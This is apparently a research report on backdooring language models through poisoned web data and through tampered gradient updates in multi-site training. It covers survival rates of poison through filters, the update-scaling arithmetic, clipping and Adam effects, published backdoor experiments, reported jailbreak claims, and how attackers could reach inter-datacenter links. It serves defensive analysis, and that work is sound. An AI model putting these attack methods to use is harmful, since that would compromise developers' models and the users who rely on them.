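Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus. But the comments in their study averaged 37.5 words (roughly 50 tokens), while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which means placing 210,000 if 4% survive.

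The low survival rate also has little to do with poison, because the filters discard most of the web. Pages with their ordinary comments passed the same filters only 7.2% of the time. The survival rate, s, varies widely between filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that writes plausible but false material for AI crawlers, on three public sets of filters, and 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it survived. To get 250 such documents through, an attacker would need to publish about 250,000, 1,900 or 500 respectively. An attacker who doesn't know which filters the developer uses can't tell how many to publish.

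Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test on a finished corpus, FineWeb. Common Crawl had captured 36 junk pages from a single site in two of its 2025 crawls. They searched the corresponding parts of FineWeb, which contain more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36. That is about 3%, the same rate at which the site's pages passed the researchers' own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters.

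The formula gives an average, so an attacker who publishes exactly 250/s documents will fall short about half the time. If each document survived or failed independently, the standard deviation would be √(N × s × (1 − s)), which is at most 16 documents here, and publishing about 14% more would make a shortfall unlikely. But documents from the same source tend to fail together, as when a developer blocks a website and removes everything on it.

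A low survival rate makes the campaign more expensive and more visible. At 4%, the attacker leaves 24 rejected documents online for every one that gets through, and at 0.13%, about 770. Moderators, search engines and researchers can find these documents. The documents must also share the trigger and the unwanted behaviour for the model to learn them, so someone who finds a few can search for the rest.

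### DeepSeek R1 and the Pravda network

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that such attacks are already happening. For example, they say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. They say this gave R1 a backdoor that let users get around its safety rules.

Their source for this is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, so the claim rests on the account of the person who claims to have done it. To prove it, someone would have to show that the text was in R1's training data and that it changed R1's behavior, and getting R1 to break its rules in a conversation shows neither.

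According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said that an 11-word prompt had made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max ignore its restrictions. Pliny said the prompt made the model's search tool fetch instructions that Pliny had put on the web months earlier. If so, the instructions reached the model while it was answering, and would have worked even if they had never been in its training data.

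The same question arises with the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian articles in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to its test questions. Some answers linked to the network's articles, which suggests that those chatbots had found them by searching the web. There is good evidence that the network publishes on a large scale and that chatbots sometimes repeat its claims, but it is much less clear that its articles have changed any model through training, or that they are meant to. Even if they had, a false claim that a model repeats to everyone is not a backdoor.

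Graf and colleagues tested the effect of planted opinions by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of tokens came from text favouring one brand over its competitor. The largest model preferred that brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to less than 3 points.

The junk pages from opponents of AI are better evidence that outsiders can get text into a corpus, because researchers found one in FineWeb. They didn't train a model on this material, so they can't say how it would affect a model.

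### Provenance, filtering and rewriting

A provenance record lists where each document came from and when a crawler collected it. If a developer later learns that a website was serving poison, they can use the record to find which documents to remove and which models have already trained on them. Searching for the poisoned text itself may not work, because a source like Poison Fountain generates different text for every visitor. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had to rely on crawl records to identify what had come from it.

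Someone still has to find out that the website is bad. The researchers in that study learned the addresses from public posts by people who supported the tools, but a state would be unlikely to announce its own. Graf and colleagues suggest precautions that don't require knowing the source, such as handling comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where strangers can post, but they haven't tested them. Banerjee and Aarne describe data auditing, which includes both provenance records and filters for poison, as significantly underdeveloped.

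Hashes protect web text less well than they protect lists of images. An image's hash shows that the file is the one the dataset's makers originally saw. A fresh crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare with, and web pages often change for legitimate reasons. A developer can hash its corpus after collecting it, which would expose later tampering, but any poison collected with the corpus would have a valid hash.

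Ordinary quality filters are designed to remove bad writing, so they may miss well-written poison. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran poisoned data from three published attacks, and clean versions of the same data, through public filters. The shares of poisoned and clean data that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Human checkers found errors in two-thirds of a sample of code from Poison Fountain, yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public code filter, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

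In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect poisoned examples by their effect on the model. Their filter computes each example's gradient in the model's last layer. Gradients from clean examples lie mostly along a few dominant directions, while those from poisoned examples are spread over more. In 16 tests on fine-tuning data, the filter caught every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model.

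The filter also flagged clean examples. On one of the four datasets, where a tenth of the examples were poisoned, it flagged about 9% of the clean ones, judging by the published scores. A corpus of ten trillion tokens might contain ten billion documents, so at that rate a developer would discard 900 million clean documents to catch 250 poisoned ones. That could be tolerable, since developers already discard so much of the web.

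A bigger problem is the filter's threshold, which it normally sets by finding two clusters of scores, one clean and one poisoned. In ten billion documents, 250 poisoned ones would be far too few to form a visible cluster, so the filter would fall back on a preset threshold. Zhao and colleagues tested poison at 1% or more of the data, which is at least 400,000 times the concentration here.

Filters that search for the attacker's subject can also miss poison. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data that made models favor a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The data still had this effect on models from several developers after researchers removed every example that mentioned the subject.

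A developer can defend against poison by rewriting the training data, without having to recognise which documents are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite poisoned fine-tuning data before training, with similar harmless examples to guide it. Across five attacks and four models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, this cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, or to 40.2% without the harmless examples. In a timing test, the guided version took 38.5% longer than training and running the model with no defence. For pretraining, the developer would have to generate about as much text as it wanted to protect, potentially trillions of tokens.

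Rewriting documents removes some kinds of poison far more often than others. Graf and colleagues had a small commercial model paraphrase documents that had already passed the filters. The poison for a gibberish backdoor survived in 1.2% of documents and an artificial trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%, but a plainly worded false claim survived in 65.3%. At the earlier survival rate of 4%, paraphrasing every document would raise the number an attacker has to publish from 6,250 to about 520,000 for the gibberish backdoor, but only to about 9,600 for the false claim. The most successful backdoor for agents used a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests. A paraphrase might well preserve that kind of trigger, but Graf and colleagues didn't test it.

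## What an altered update can do to a model

An attacker who tampers with updates has to decide which numbers to change and by how much. The attacker can calculate the size of the change with simple arithmetic. Finding a change that plants a backdoor is harder, and the experiments that have succeeded were all far smaller than frontier pretraining.

### How averaging dilutes a false update

When n sites train a model together, they average their gradients:

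g = (1/n) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Suppose an attacker wants to shift this average by d, a list with one number for each weight. Adding d to one site's gradient shifts the average by only d/n, so the attacker has to add n × d instead:

(1/n) × (g₁ + n × d + g₂ + … + gₙ) = g + d

If a weight's gradient is about 0.4 at each of two sites, an attacker can raise the average by 0.1 by adding 0.2 to one site's gradient. The resulting 0.6 would hardly stand out. The same shift is much harder in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train one model without sharing their data and a central server averages their updates. With 1,000 participants, the attacker would have to add 100 to one participant's gradient, about 250 times its ordinary value.

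Averaging protects a developer that trains across two sites less than it protects a federated network of phones, because each site supplies half of every update. Rules for rejecting outlying updates need an honest majority, which two sites don't have if one is sending false numbers.

The learning rate η also matters, because a shift of d moves the weights by only η × d. In large models η is usually below 0.001, so to move a weight by a given amount in one plain step, the attacker would need a d more than a thousand times that amount, and it's easier to make small changes over many steps.

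### Clipping, adaptive optimisers and sharding

Before using the averaged gradient to update the model, most developers apply gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). If the gradient is longer than the limit, the software shrinks all its numbers by the same proportion.

Suppose gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1, the honest gradient has length 0.5, and the attacker adds a vector d of length 5 at right angles to it. After clipping, the attacker's part has a length of about 0.995 and the honest part about 0.1. The step is almost entirely the attacker's, but it is no bigger than an ordinary large step. Clipping therefore limits how far one false update can move a model, but it does not remove the false part.

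Adaptive optimisers make the result harder to predict. The best known is Adam, which changes each weight by roughly

−η × m / √v

where m is a running average of that weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If an attacker multiplies a weight's gradients by ten at every step, m and √v both grow tenfold and the weight moves as before. A small but steady push can have a large effect on a weight whose gradients are usually tiny.

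A single very large gradient moves a weight only slightly. Under common settings, each step replaces 10% of m (the running average of gradients) and 5% of v (the running average of their squares). A one-off spike that dwarfs all other gradients therefore moves the weight by about 0.45 × η (the learning rate) at once, and by about 6 × η in total as the averages decay, however large the spike is. To predict the effect of a smaller change, the attacker would need to know m and v, which normally stay on the training chips, or estimate them from a long record of gradients.

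If the model is sharded, meaning each chip stores only a slice of it, an attacker on the link would have to cut d into matching slices and work out which traffic belongs to which weights.

Timing also makes it difficult for an attacker to tailor d to the current step. The chips compute gradients from the last layer back to the first, and according to Li and colleagues, each layer's gradients can be sent as soon as they are ready. The attacker would therefore have to alter the last layers' gradients before the first layers' gradients existed. Software on a training machine would not have this problem, because a compromised component there can read and change gradients just before the weights change, as *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes.

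### Giving an update the influence of a document

A poisoned document affects a model only through its gradient. If a batch has B tokens, the document has L tokens, and u is the document's average gradient per token, then the document contributes (L/B) × u to the batch's average gradient. If the updates from n sites are averaged equally, a tamperer could make the same contribution by adding n × (L/B) × u to one site's update. The model would then change almost exactly as if the document had been in the batch. More generally, the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that anyone can turn a data poisoning attack into a false update by training on the poisoned data and sending the result.

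The change would be small. If a batch contains 2 million tokens, a document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the 250-document experiments, makes up 0.084% of the tokens in that step. If two sites each process half the batch, the alteration would give the document the weight of 0.17% of one site's tokens.

A document's share of the tokens can understate its share of the gradient, though. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) compares the size and direction of poisoned and clean gradients, both of which can differ. Clean gradients also partly cancel one another. A batch of 2 million tokens holds about 1,190 documents of this length. If their gradients were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the average would be about 3% as long as a single document's gradient. One document's contribution would then be about 3% as long as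 the average, well above its 0.084% share of the tokens.

That is an extreme case, because real documents push the model partly in the same direction, so their gradients cancel less. The true figure could still be higher if the poisoned text had an unusually large gradient. These figures are calculated, and nobody has demonstrated an attack based on them.

An attacker could imitate 250 poisoned documents by altering the updates from 250 training steps. At 2 million tokens per step, a run of ten trillion tokens has 5 million steps, so the attacker would alter one in 20,000. Unlike someone who poisons pretraining data, the attacker could also choose which steps to alter, and could wait until pretraining is nearly over so that the backdoor has less time to fade.

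An update that imitates a poisoned document has the same limits as the document. If 250 documents can plant only a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, 250 imitations of them should do no better. Hu and colleagues' strongest result used 100 million poisoned tokens. If each altered update imitated poisoning 0.1% of a 2-million-token batch, or 2,000 tokens, the attacker would have to alter 50,000 steps to match that amount.

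The attacker would also need the model's current weights, because u depends on them, and enough hardware to run the model. An attacker who could read the traffic between buildings might collect the weights there if the link carries parameters, as it does in Meta's large job. If only gradients cross the link, the attacker would have to get the weights another way or work from an old copy. How quickly an old copy becomes useless during pretraining is unknown.

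### Whether documents can do everything that updates can

A tamperer can also send updates that no training document would produce. If those updates could only change the model in ways that poisoned documents can, a state's only advantages from tampering would be better timing and a way past the data filters.

In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping and colleagues poisoned training images with small changes that made the images' gradients point in a chosen direction. Image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, then misclassified a particular picture. This attack had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor, but it showed that data could steer the training of a modern network towards a specific error.

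Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a much stronger link for simpler models. ("Byzantine" participants are those who may send anything at all.) They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user has their own model and a shared global model ties these together. They showed that a user can pull the global model to a chosen target with false gradients if and only if the user can bring it as close as they like to that target with a false dataset.

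The proof needs several conditions:

- Each user's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex. Roughly, it is shaped like a single bowl, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
- The learning rate is constant, and the false gradients settle down to a fixed value.
- A user who supplies enough honest data eventually gets the model they want, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning.
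- The penalty that ties each user's model to the global one takes one of three standard forms, although the proof also covers some others.

Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models, can meet the learning condition. In one version of linear regression, a single false data point is enough. But its values must grow with the number of users, roughly as n × d, so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid this by using many points of ordinary size.

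Another test of the attack used handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. With 2,000 specially made images, the attacker largely succeeded under one of the standard penalties. An attack with false gradients had failed under another.

Deep neural networks, including language models, generally don't meet the theorem's conditions. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not what the network does, so no single set of weights is best for a user. Farhadkhani and colleagues note an exception for fine-tuning that changes only a network's last layer, provided the attacker can produce data that the frozen layers turn into the required numbers. Pretraining changes every layer, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

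In tests on neural networks, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, computed a harmful gradient and then searched for images that would produce something close to it. Such images may not exist, because an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than a typical network has weights. Text gives an attacker even less room for fine adjustment, since a token can't be changed by a small fraction.

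The attacker also knew the model's weights at every step and made new poison each time, which someone who publishes web pages can't do. The attacker didn't see the clean data in the batch but had other data of the same kind. The attack aimed to ruin a classifier that sorted pictures into ten categories, where guessing would score 10%.

False gradients ruined the classifier with both plain gradient descent and the Adam optimizer, even when they made up only 1% of each batch. Poisoned images were less reliable. At 1% with plain gradient descent, the most effective version made training collapse in three of four runs. With Adam, poisoned images never ruined the model. When they made up a fifth of each batch, its best accuracy fell from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, and reaching that took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four.

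So false updates could do more than poisoned data, and the difference was greatest with the kind of optimiser that large language models use. But these updates wrecked the model, and a backdoor has to leave almost all of the model's behaviour intact. The extra freedom might let an attacker plant a backdoor in fewer steps, or plant one that survives post-training better. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

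### Backdoors planted through updates

The early evidence comes from federated learning. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues had one participant train a backdoored copy of the shared model and then enlarge its difference from the original, so that the copy would survive averaging. If G is the current shared model and X the backdoored one, the participant sends approximately

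G + (n/η) × (X − G)

This is the n × d rule divided by the server's learning rate, η. In both of the study's tasks, n/η was 100. The method assumes that the honest participants' changes roughly cancel out, an assumption that becomes more accurate as training nears its end.

The experiments covered two tasks, classifying images with 100 participants and predicting the next word in Reddit posts with about 83,000. A single false update in a single round brought the backdoor's success rate close to 100% without hurting the model's ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data from one participant in one round failed to plant the backdoor. The success rate of a backdoor planted by a false update fell over later rounds, faster when the trigger was a common sentence, probably because honest participants had similar sentences in their data. Even a fairly weak word-prediction backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds.

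Attackers who took part repeatedly also did better with false updates than with poisoned data. For images, controlling 1% of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. For word prediction, the paper's figures are inconsistent. The introduction compares 8 attackers with 400 data poisoners, a ratio of 50, while the results section compares 0.01% of participants with 2.5%, a ratio of 250. The advantage is large at either ratio, partly because data poisoning is weak when a server averages its effects with thousands of honest updates. With two sites, averaging weakens it much less.

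Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argue that synchronous training, in which participants' gradients change the shared model directly at each step, would be even easier to backdoor, because simply training on backdoored examples would be enough. They did not test this claim, but it would be important if true, since developers that train across several sites mostly use synchronous training.

Replacing a model in one round may not work in a frontier run, because Adam would blunt a single huge update and clipping would shrink it. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), another study of federated learning, reports that making the attacker's weights five and ten times larger raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

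Unlike the attackers in these studies, the attacker in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) cannot see the model being changed. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties train a model together while the data and weights stay hidden from all of them. A dishonest party can still add errors of its choosing to the results of multiplications. Jagielski and colleagues worked out how to use such errors to shift, enlarge or cancel gradients, and so imitate data poisoning without seeing the hidden values.

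They found the attacks practical in simulations and argue that the risk of detection would be close to zero. The models they considered, such as logistic regression and other classifiers, are much simpler than a frontier language model, and their attacker took part in the training. Still, secrecy alone may not protect an update, because someone who can't read the numbers may be able to change them to their advantage.

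### Attacks on language models

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model that several participants were fine-tuning together. The model was Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, split by pipeline parallelism into four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled only the second stage, so it saw neither the users' text nor the model's answers.

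Before the joint training, the attacker made a backdoored version of its own stage, leaving the other three unchanged, and recorded the difference between the backdoored and original weights. During the joint training, which used conversations about finance, it added this difference to its stage in small portions. The fine-tuning went almost as well as it did without the attack.

When the trigger was present, the finished model answered 94% of unsafe prompts, as judged by another language model. A model fine-tuned without the attack gave unsafe answers to about 20%, so the backdoor added roughly 74 percentage points. After further training to restore safe behaviour, the attack still worked on more than 60% of the prompts. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, the safety training removed the backdoor.

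This backdoor looks more durable than some planted by poisoning. For example, safety training on clean data almost eliminated the compliance backdoors studied by Sanderson and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models, data and safety training. Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model on one fine-tuning dataset and list more extensive testing as future work.

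Their attacker was also a legitimate participant that changed weights it already held, and didn't tamper with anything in transit. It knew the original model and which layers were its own. In data-parallel training, someone who altered gradients could aim for the same change in weights, but would have to account for how clipping and the optimiser transform the gradients before the weights are updated.

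Preparing the change in advance would also be harder in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because pretraining starts from random weights and transforms them. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and usually leaves most of its behaviour in place, so a change computed beforehand can still fit the model later. A tamperer might do best near the end of pretraining, when the model changes more slowly, but nobody has tested this.

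*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a dishonest central server in federated fine-tuning. The server computes the average, so it can change the result directly and doesn't have to overcome the factor n. In most of the tests, four clients trained question-answering models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, mental health or legal questions. The backdoor made the model insert an advertisement, such as a recommendation for a particular clinic, into an otherwise normal answer.

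The server had no access to the clients' data, but it recovered some of the words from their updates and had another language model write similar questions and answers around them. Just before release, it trained the final averaged model on this material, with advertisements added to some of the answers. In the main tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was between 90% and 100%, and answers to questions without the trigger stayed about as good as before.

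The recovered words helped keep the training material close to the clients' own. In a preliminary test on medical questions, the unmodified model's answers scored 7.69 out of 10. Training on invented material gave an attack success rate of 93%, but lowered the score for answers without the trigger to 4.67. With a public medical dataset, the success rate was only 32%. With the clients' real data, the success rate was 95% and the score was 7.47. A tamperer who knows nothing about a developer's training data might likewise find it hard to plant a backdoor without damaging the model.

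A tamperer probably could not recover words from frontier gradients in the same way. The method works best when a batch has fewer tokens than the width of the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands. Each client in the study trained on five examples at a time. A site's total gradient in a frontier run covers millions of tokens, so the pattern used to recover the words should largely disappear.

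Zhu and colleagues inserted their backdoor just before release because they expected honest updates to weaken one inserted earlier. Someone who tampers with pretraining can't wait that long, because all of post-training comes later.

### The missing pretraining experiment

A search of research papers posted since 2025 found none that demonstrated a working backdoor planted by altering updates in transit during large-scale pretraining. The search did not cover news reports or other websites, and a state that planted such a backdoor, or its victim, would probably not publish the case. Still, the claim that tampering could backdoor a frontier model rests on arithmetic and on experiments done under quite different conditions.

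In every backdoor experiment described here, the attacker took part in the training or ran the server, and none was an outsider on a network link. The language models had at most about 8 billion parameters and were attacked during fine-tuning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did attack two models during their main training, but the larger had 10 million parameters.

In the most useful missing experiment, researchers would pretrain a model on two groups of machines and have their own software alter one group's gradients before averaging, so nobody would need to break into a network. They could start by adding the gradients of the same 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, which should plant the same gibberish backdoor if the arithmetic is right. They could then try updates that no document would produce, with Adam and clipping switched on, and count how many altered steps a backdoor needs.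 Putting the model through full post-training would show whether such updates make a backdoor last longer than document gradients do. Another run could give the attacker only an old copy of the weights, which would be closer to the position of a state that can reach the link but not the machines.

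## Getting at the traffic between sites: access and cost

In the experiments that planted backdoors through false updates, the attacker was already taking part in the training. A state would first have to gain that access, and how hard that is depends mostly on how the developer protects the link between its sites. If the link is unencrypted, the state could alter updates from somewhere along the cable. Authenticated encryption hides the traffic and lets the receiver reject anything altered on the way, so the state would then usually need to control a machine at one end. Through many of these machines, it could also reach the training code, data or weights, which offer easier ways to plant a backdoor.

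### Three positions on a link

An attacker who can only read a link copies the traffic, for instance by diverting a little of the light in a fibre. The sites still receive the correct updates, so the model is unaffected. The copy may help an attacker who hopes to tamper later, because choosing a useful change requires the model's current weights and perhaps a long record of gradients.

To change traffic between the sites, the attacker must control a device that receives each packet (the small unit in which networks carry data), alters it or leaves it alone, and sends it on without much delay. The attacker could add a device to the cable, which would normally interrupt the link during installation, or take over a router already on the route.

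An endpoint is a machine at either end of the link that handles the traffic unencrypted, such as a training server or the router that sends a site's traffic out. From there an attacker can change an update before one site encrypts it or after the other decrypts it.

| Position | Unencrypted link | Link with authenticated encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the fibre | Can copy gradients, and parameters if they cross the link | Can see only how much traffic passes, and when |
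| Changing what passes | Can alter updates | Can delay or block traffic, but the receiver rejects altered packets |
| Controlling an endpoint | Can read and alter updates | Can read and alter updates |

Unencrypted packets carry a checksum, a short number computed from their contents, but it catches only accidental errors. An attacker who changes a gradient from 0.4 to 0.6 can compute a new checksum to match, and the receiver will accept the packet.

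Altering traffic on a fast link would still be difficult in practice. *Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers* (Shokarev, 2025) describes a test by the equipment maker Juniper in which four GPUs exchanged data over 50 kilometres of fibre. The routers were linked by four connections of 800 gigabits per second each and spread individual packets evenly across them. An attacker who controlled only one connection would have missed about three-quarters of every gradient. The packets were 4,194 bytes long, so a full connection would carry about 24 million of them per second.

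### How an authentication tag exposes altered traffic

Encryption by itself doesn't prevent tampering. In counter mode, a common way of encrypting, the sender combines each bit of the message with a secret bit, and the receiver uses the same secret bits to recover the message. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted traffic, the same bit flips in the recovered message. The attacker could reverse the sign of a gradient this way without reading it.

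Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag to each packet. The sender computes the tag from the packet's number, its encrypted contents and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the packet if the result doesn't match the tag. An attacker who alters the packet can't compute a matching tag without the key, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag would succeed about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. The packet's number also lets the receiver reject an old packet that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

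When a receiver discards a packet, the sender normally sends it again, and synchronous training waits until it arrives. An attacker in the middle can therefore slow or stop a training run, but can't choose what the model learns.

Operators commonly add this protection in one of two places. The first is each direct connection between neighbouring network devices, which MACsec (Media Access Control Security) protects. According to Tencent Cloud's *MACsec Encryption*, it encrypts traffic with AES-GCM and adds a tag to guard against tampering and forgery. Extreme Networks' *MACsec Overview* explains that the operator gives both ends the same key in advance, and the hardware then encrypts, at full link speed, everything except key-management messages.

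IPsec works one layer higher, on the packets that routers forward. It can protect a packet from one site's gateway to the other's, so the routers in between can pass it on but can't read it or alter it unnoticed. Oracle promotes MACsec on its own 10- and 100-gigabit customer connections as a way to avoid IPsec's processing overhead, but this is a vendor's claim.

The choice of encryption method affects how many machines an attacker could use. Suppose traffic runs from router A at one site, through a switching station B, to router C at the other site. With MACsec, B decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next stretch, so an attacker could alter updates at A, B or C. With IPsec between A and C, an attacker could alter them only at A or C. If the AI chips encrypted the traffic, controlling the routers wouldn't be enough either.

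### Keys, flaws and endpoints

An attacker who can't forge tags has to steal a key, find a flaw in the equipment or take over an endpoint.

A stolen key is more useful for reading traffic than for tampering with it. An attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic may be able to read it with a key obtained months later. To alter an update, the attacker must have the key before the packet arrives and be able to change the traffic in transit. Operators regularly replace the keys that encrypt packets, so one theft may not give access for long.

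A flaw in packet numbering could defeat sound encryption. AES-GCM is safe only if the sender never uses the same number twice with the same key. If a number is reused, an eavesdropper may learn enough to forge tags. The original version of MACsec had room for about 4.3 billion packet numbers, which an 800-gigabit connection with packets of Shokarev's size would use up in three minutes. Both ends would need a new key before then. A later version has a much longer counter, so keys don't need to be changed so often, but the equipment still has to number packets correctly.

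An attacker could also introduce a flaw before the equipment arrives. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, a think tank that consulted 21 security experts, lists tampering with hardware and cables before installation among the threats the industry neglects. A doctored encryption device could leak its keys or accept false packets, but a doctored cable would not defeat an authentication tag, because the keys are in the devices at the cable's ends.

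### What else an endpoint offers

Tampering with updates is rarely the easiest way to plant a backdoor from a training server, which runs the training code, reads the data and holds at least part of the model. An attacker with enough control over the server might insert poisoned documents into the stored corpus after filtering. All 250 would then survive, so the attacker wouldn't need to publish thousands. The attacker might also change the training code or alter a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. To tamper with updates, the attacker would instead have to find the right gradients in fast-moving traffic and allow for clipping, the optimiser and the way the developer has split up the model.

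An attacker who controls only a network device has fewer options. A router at the edge of a site handles gradients but doesn't store the corpus or run the training code. If parameters also cross the link, as they do between Meta's buildings, the router handles only temporary copies of them. An attacker who can't get further than the router might be able to change the model only by altering updates. Update tampering is most attractive in this situation, but it requires that the router handle the traffic unencrypted.

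Some machines fall in between. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn about firmware, the built-in software of components such as network cards and GPUs. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, and malicious firmware can survive a reinstall of everything above it. An attacker who controlled a network card's firmware would see gradients leave the server. Whether the attacker could also reach the data or code would depend on how the developer had isolated the card from the rest of the server.

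There is little public evidence on how well developers protect their endpoints. RAND grades security from SL1 to SL5, where SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders and SL5 is meant to stop a state's highest-priority operations. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). That was well over a year ago and developers may have improved since, but if she was roughly right, a capable state could have reached an endpoint at most of them.

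### What states have done to other people's traffic

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ had been copying data from the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. At the time, Google encrypted users' connections to its servers but not all the traffic between its own sites. It had already begun to encrypt those links, and it sped up the work that year. In November two Google security engineers wrote that the traffic shown in the leaked documents was now encrypted.

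Those agencies were reading the traffic between the data centres, and the report contained no allegation that they altered it. The case shows that a state could get into a private link between a large company's sites even though the company owned or leased the fibre. It also shows that the company could block this access once it decided to, at least against anyone who had neither the encryption keys nor control of an endpoint.

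There is also evidence that states alter traffic. In 2015 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a system in China that it called the Great Cannon. It intercepted unencrypted web traffic and replaced some of the scripts that web pages loaded with malicious ones. Visitors' browsers then flooded two websites with requests, one of them the code-sharing site GitHub. Swapping one script for another is simpler than planting a backdoor, which would require precise changes to billions of numbers whose meaning depends on the current state of the model. But the Great Cannon shows that a state can intercept unauthenticated traffic, change it and send it on at scale.

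The intrusions by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, came closer to the endpoints of a network. In late 2024 American officials said that the group had broken into at least nine of the country's telecommunications companies. It took records of a large number of calls, obtained the content of some calls and messages, and reached systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 American and allied agencies warned in a joint advisory that hackers whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's were using mostly publicly known flaws to target the large routers at the core of telecommunications networks, and were changing the routers to keep long-term access. IAPS reports that Chinese state groups have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years.

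The public accounts describe spying, not anyone altering traffic in transit. But someone who controls a router can often do both, and MACsec encryption on the cables doesn't stop them if the router decrypts the traffic. The use of known flaws suggests that this kind of access can be cheap for a state, although nobody has published the price of an operation against a training link.

A state that hacked a telecommunications company would not necessarily gain access to training traffic. Microsoft connects its AI data centres with dedicated fibre, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and traffic on such a network doesn't have to pass through a telecommunications company's routers. In that case, the developer or its cloud provider would run the routers that carry the traffic, and the state would have to break into those.

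### What cloud providers promise

Google Cloud encrypts and authenticates data at one or more network layers when it leaves the physical boundaries that Google or its contractors control. Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices* reports that in 2017 Google authenticated data inside those boundaries but didn't always encrypt it. Authentication matters more than encryption for update tampering, because it exposes altered traffic even when a spy can read it.

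Microsoft encrypts customer traffic with MACsec whenever it moves between Azure data centres, according to Microsoft's *Network encryption planning for enterprise-scale*. This protects traffic on the cables, but the routers at each end of a link decrypt it, so any data the customer hasn't encrypted separately is readable there.

A developer that splits training between its own site and a rented one can't assume the same protection. Microsoft doesn't encrypt traffic by default on ExpressRoute, its private connection between a customer's network and its own. On the version that supports MACsec, the customer must turn it on and supply the key. Google's equivalent service protects traffic only between the customer's router and the edge of Google's network. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* recommends adding IPsec or TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

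These promises cover customers' data, so they don't establish how Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta protect their own training runs. Training traffic may also need different technology. Google Cloud's listed methods include TLS and ALTS, a Google system for authenticating and encrypting connections between its services. Both usually protect connections between programs. Training clusters often use remote direct memory access, in which a network card writes straight into another machine's memory and bypasses much of the software involved in those connections. Google also lists PSP, a protocol that network cards can run in hardware. PSP would suit training better, but the listing doesn't prove that Google uses it for gradients.

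To judge whether an outsider could tamper with updates, a customer or regulator would need to know where the encryption starts and ends, who holds the keys, and whether any device in between decrypts the traffic. A company that says "We encrypt data between data centres" could mean that the data is encrypted all the way from chip to chip, or only from one router to the next.

### The cost of encryption at 800 gigabits per second

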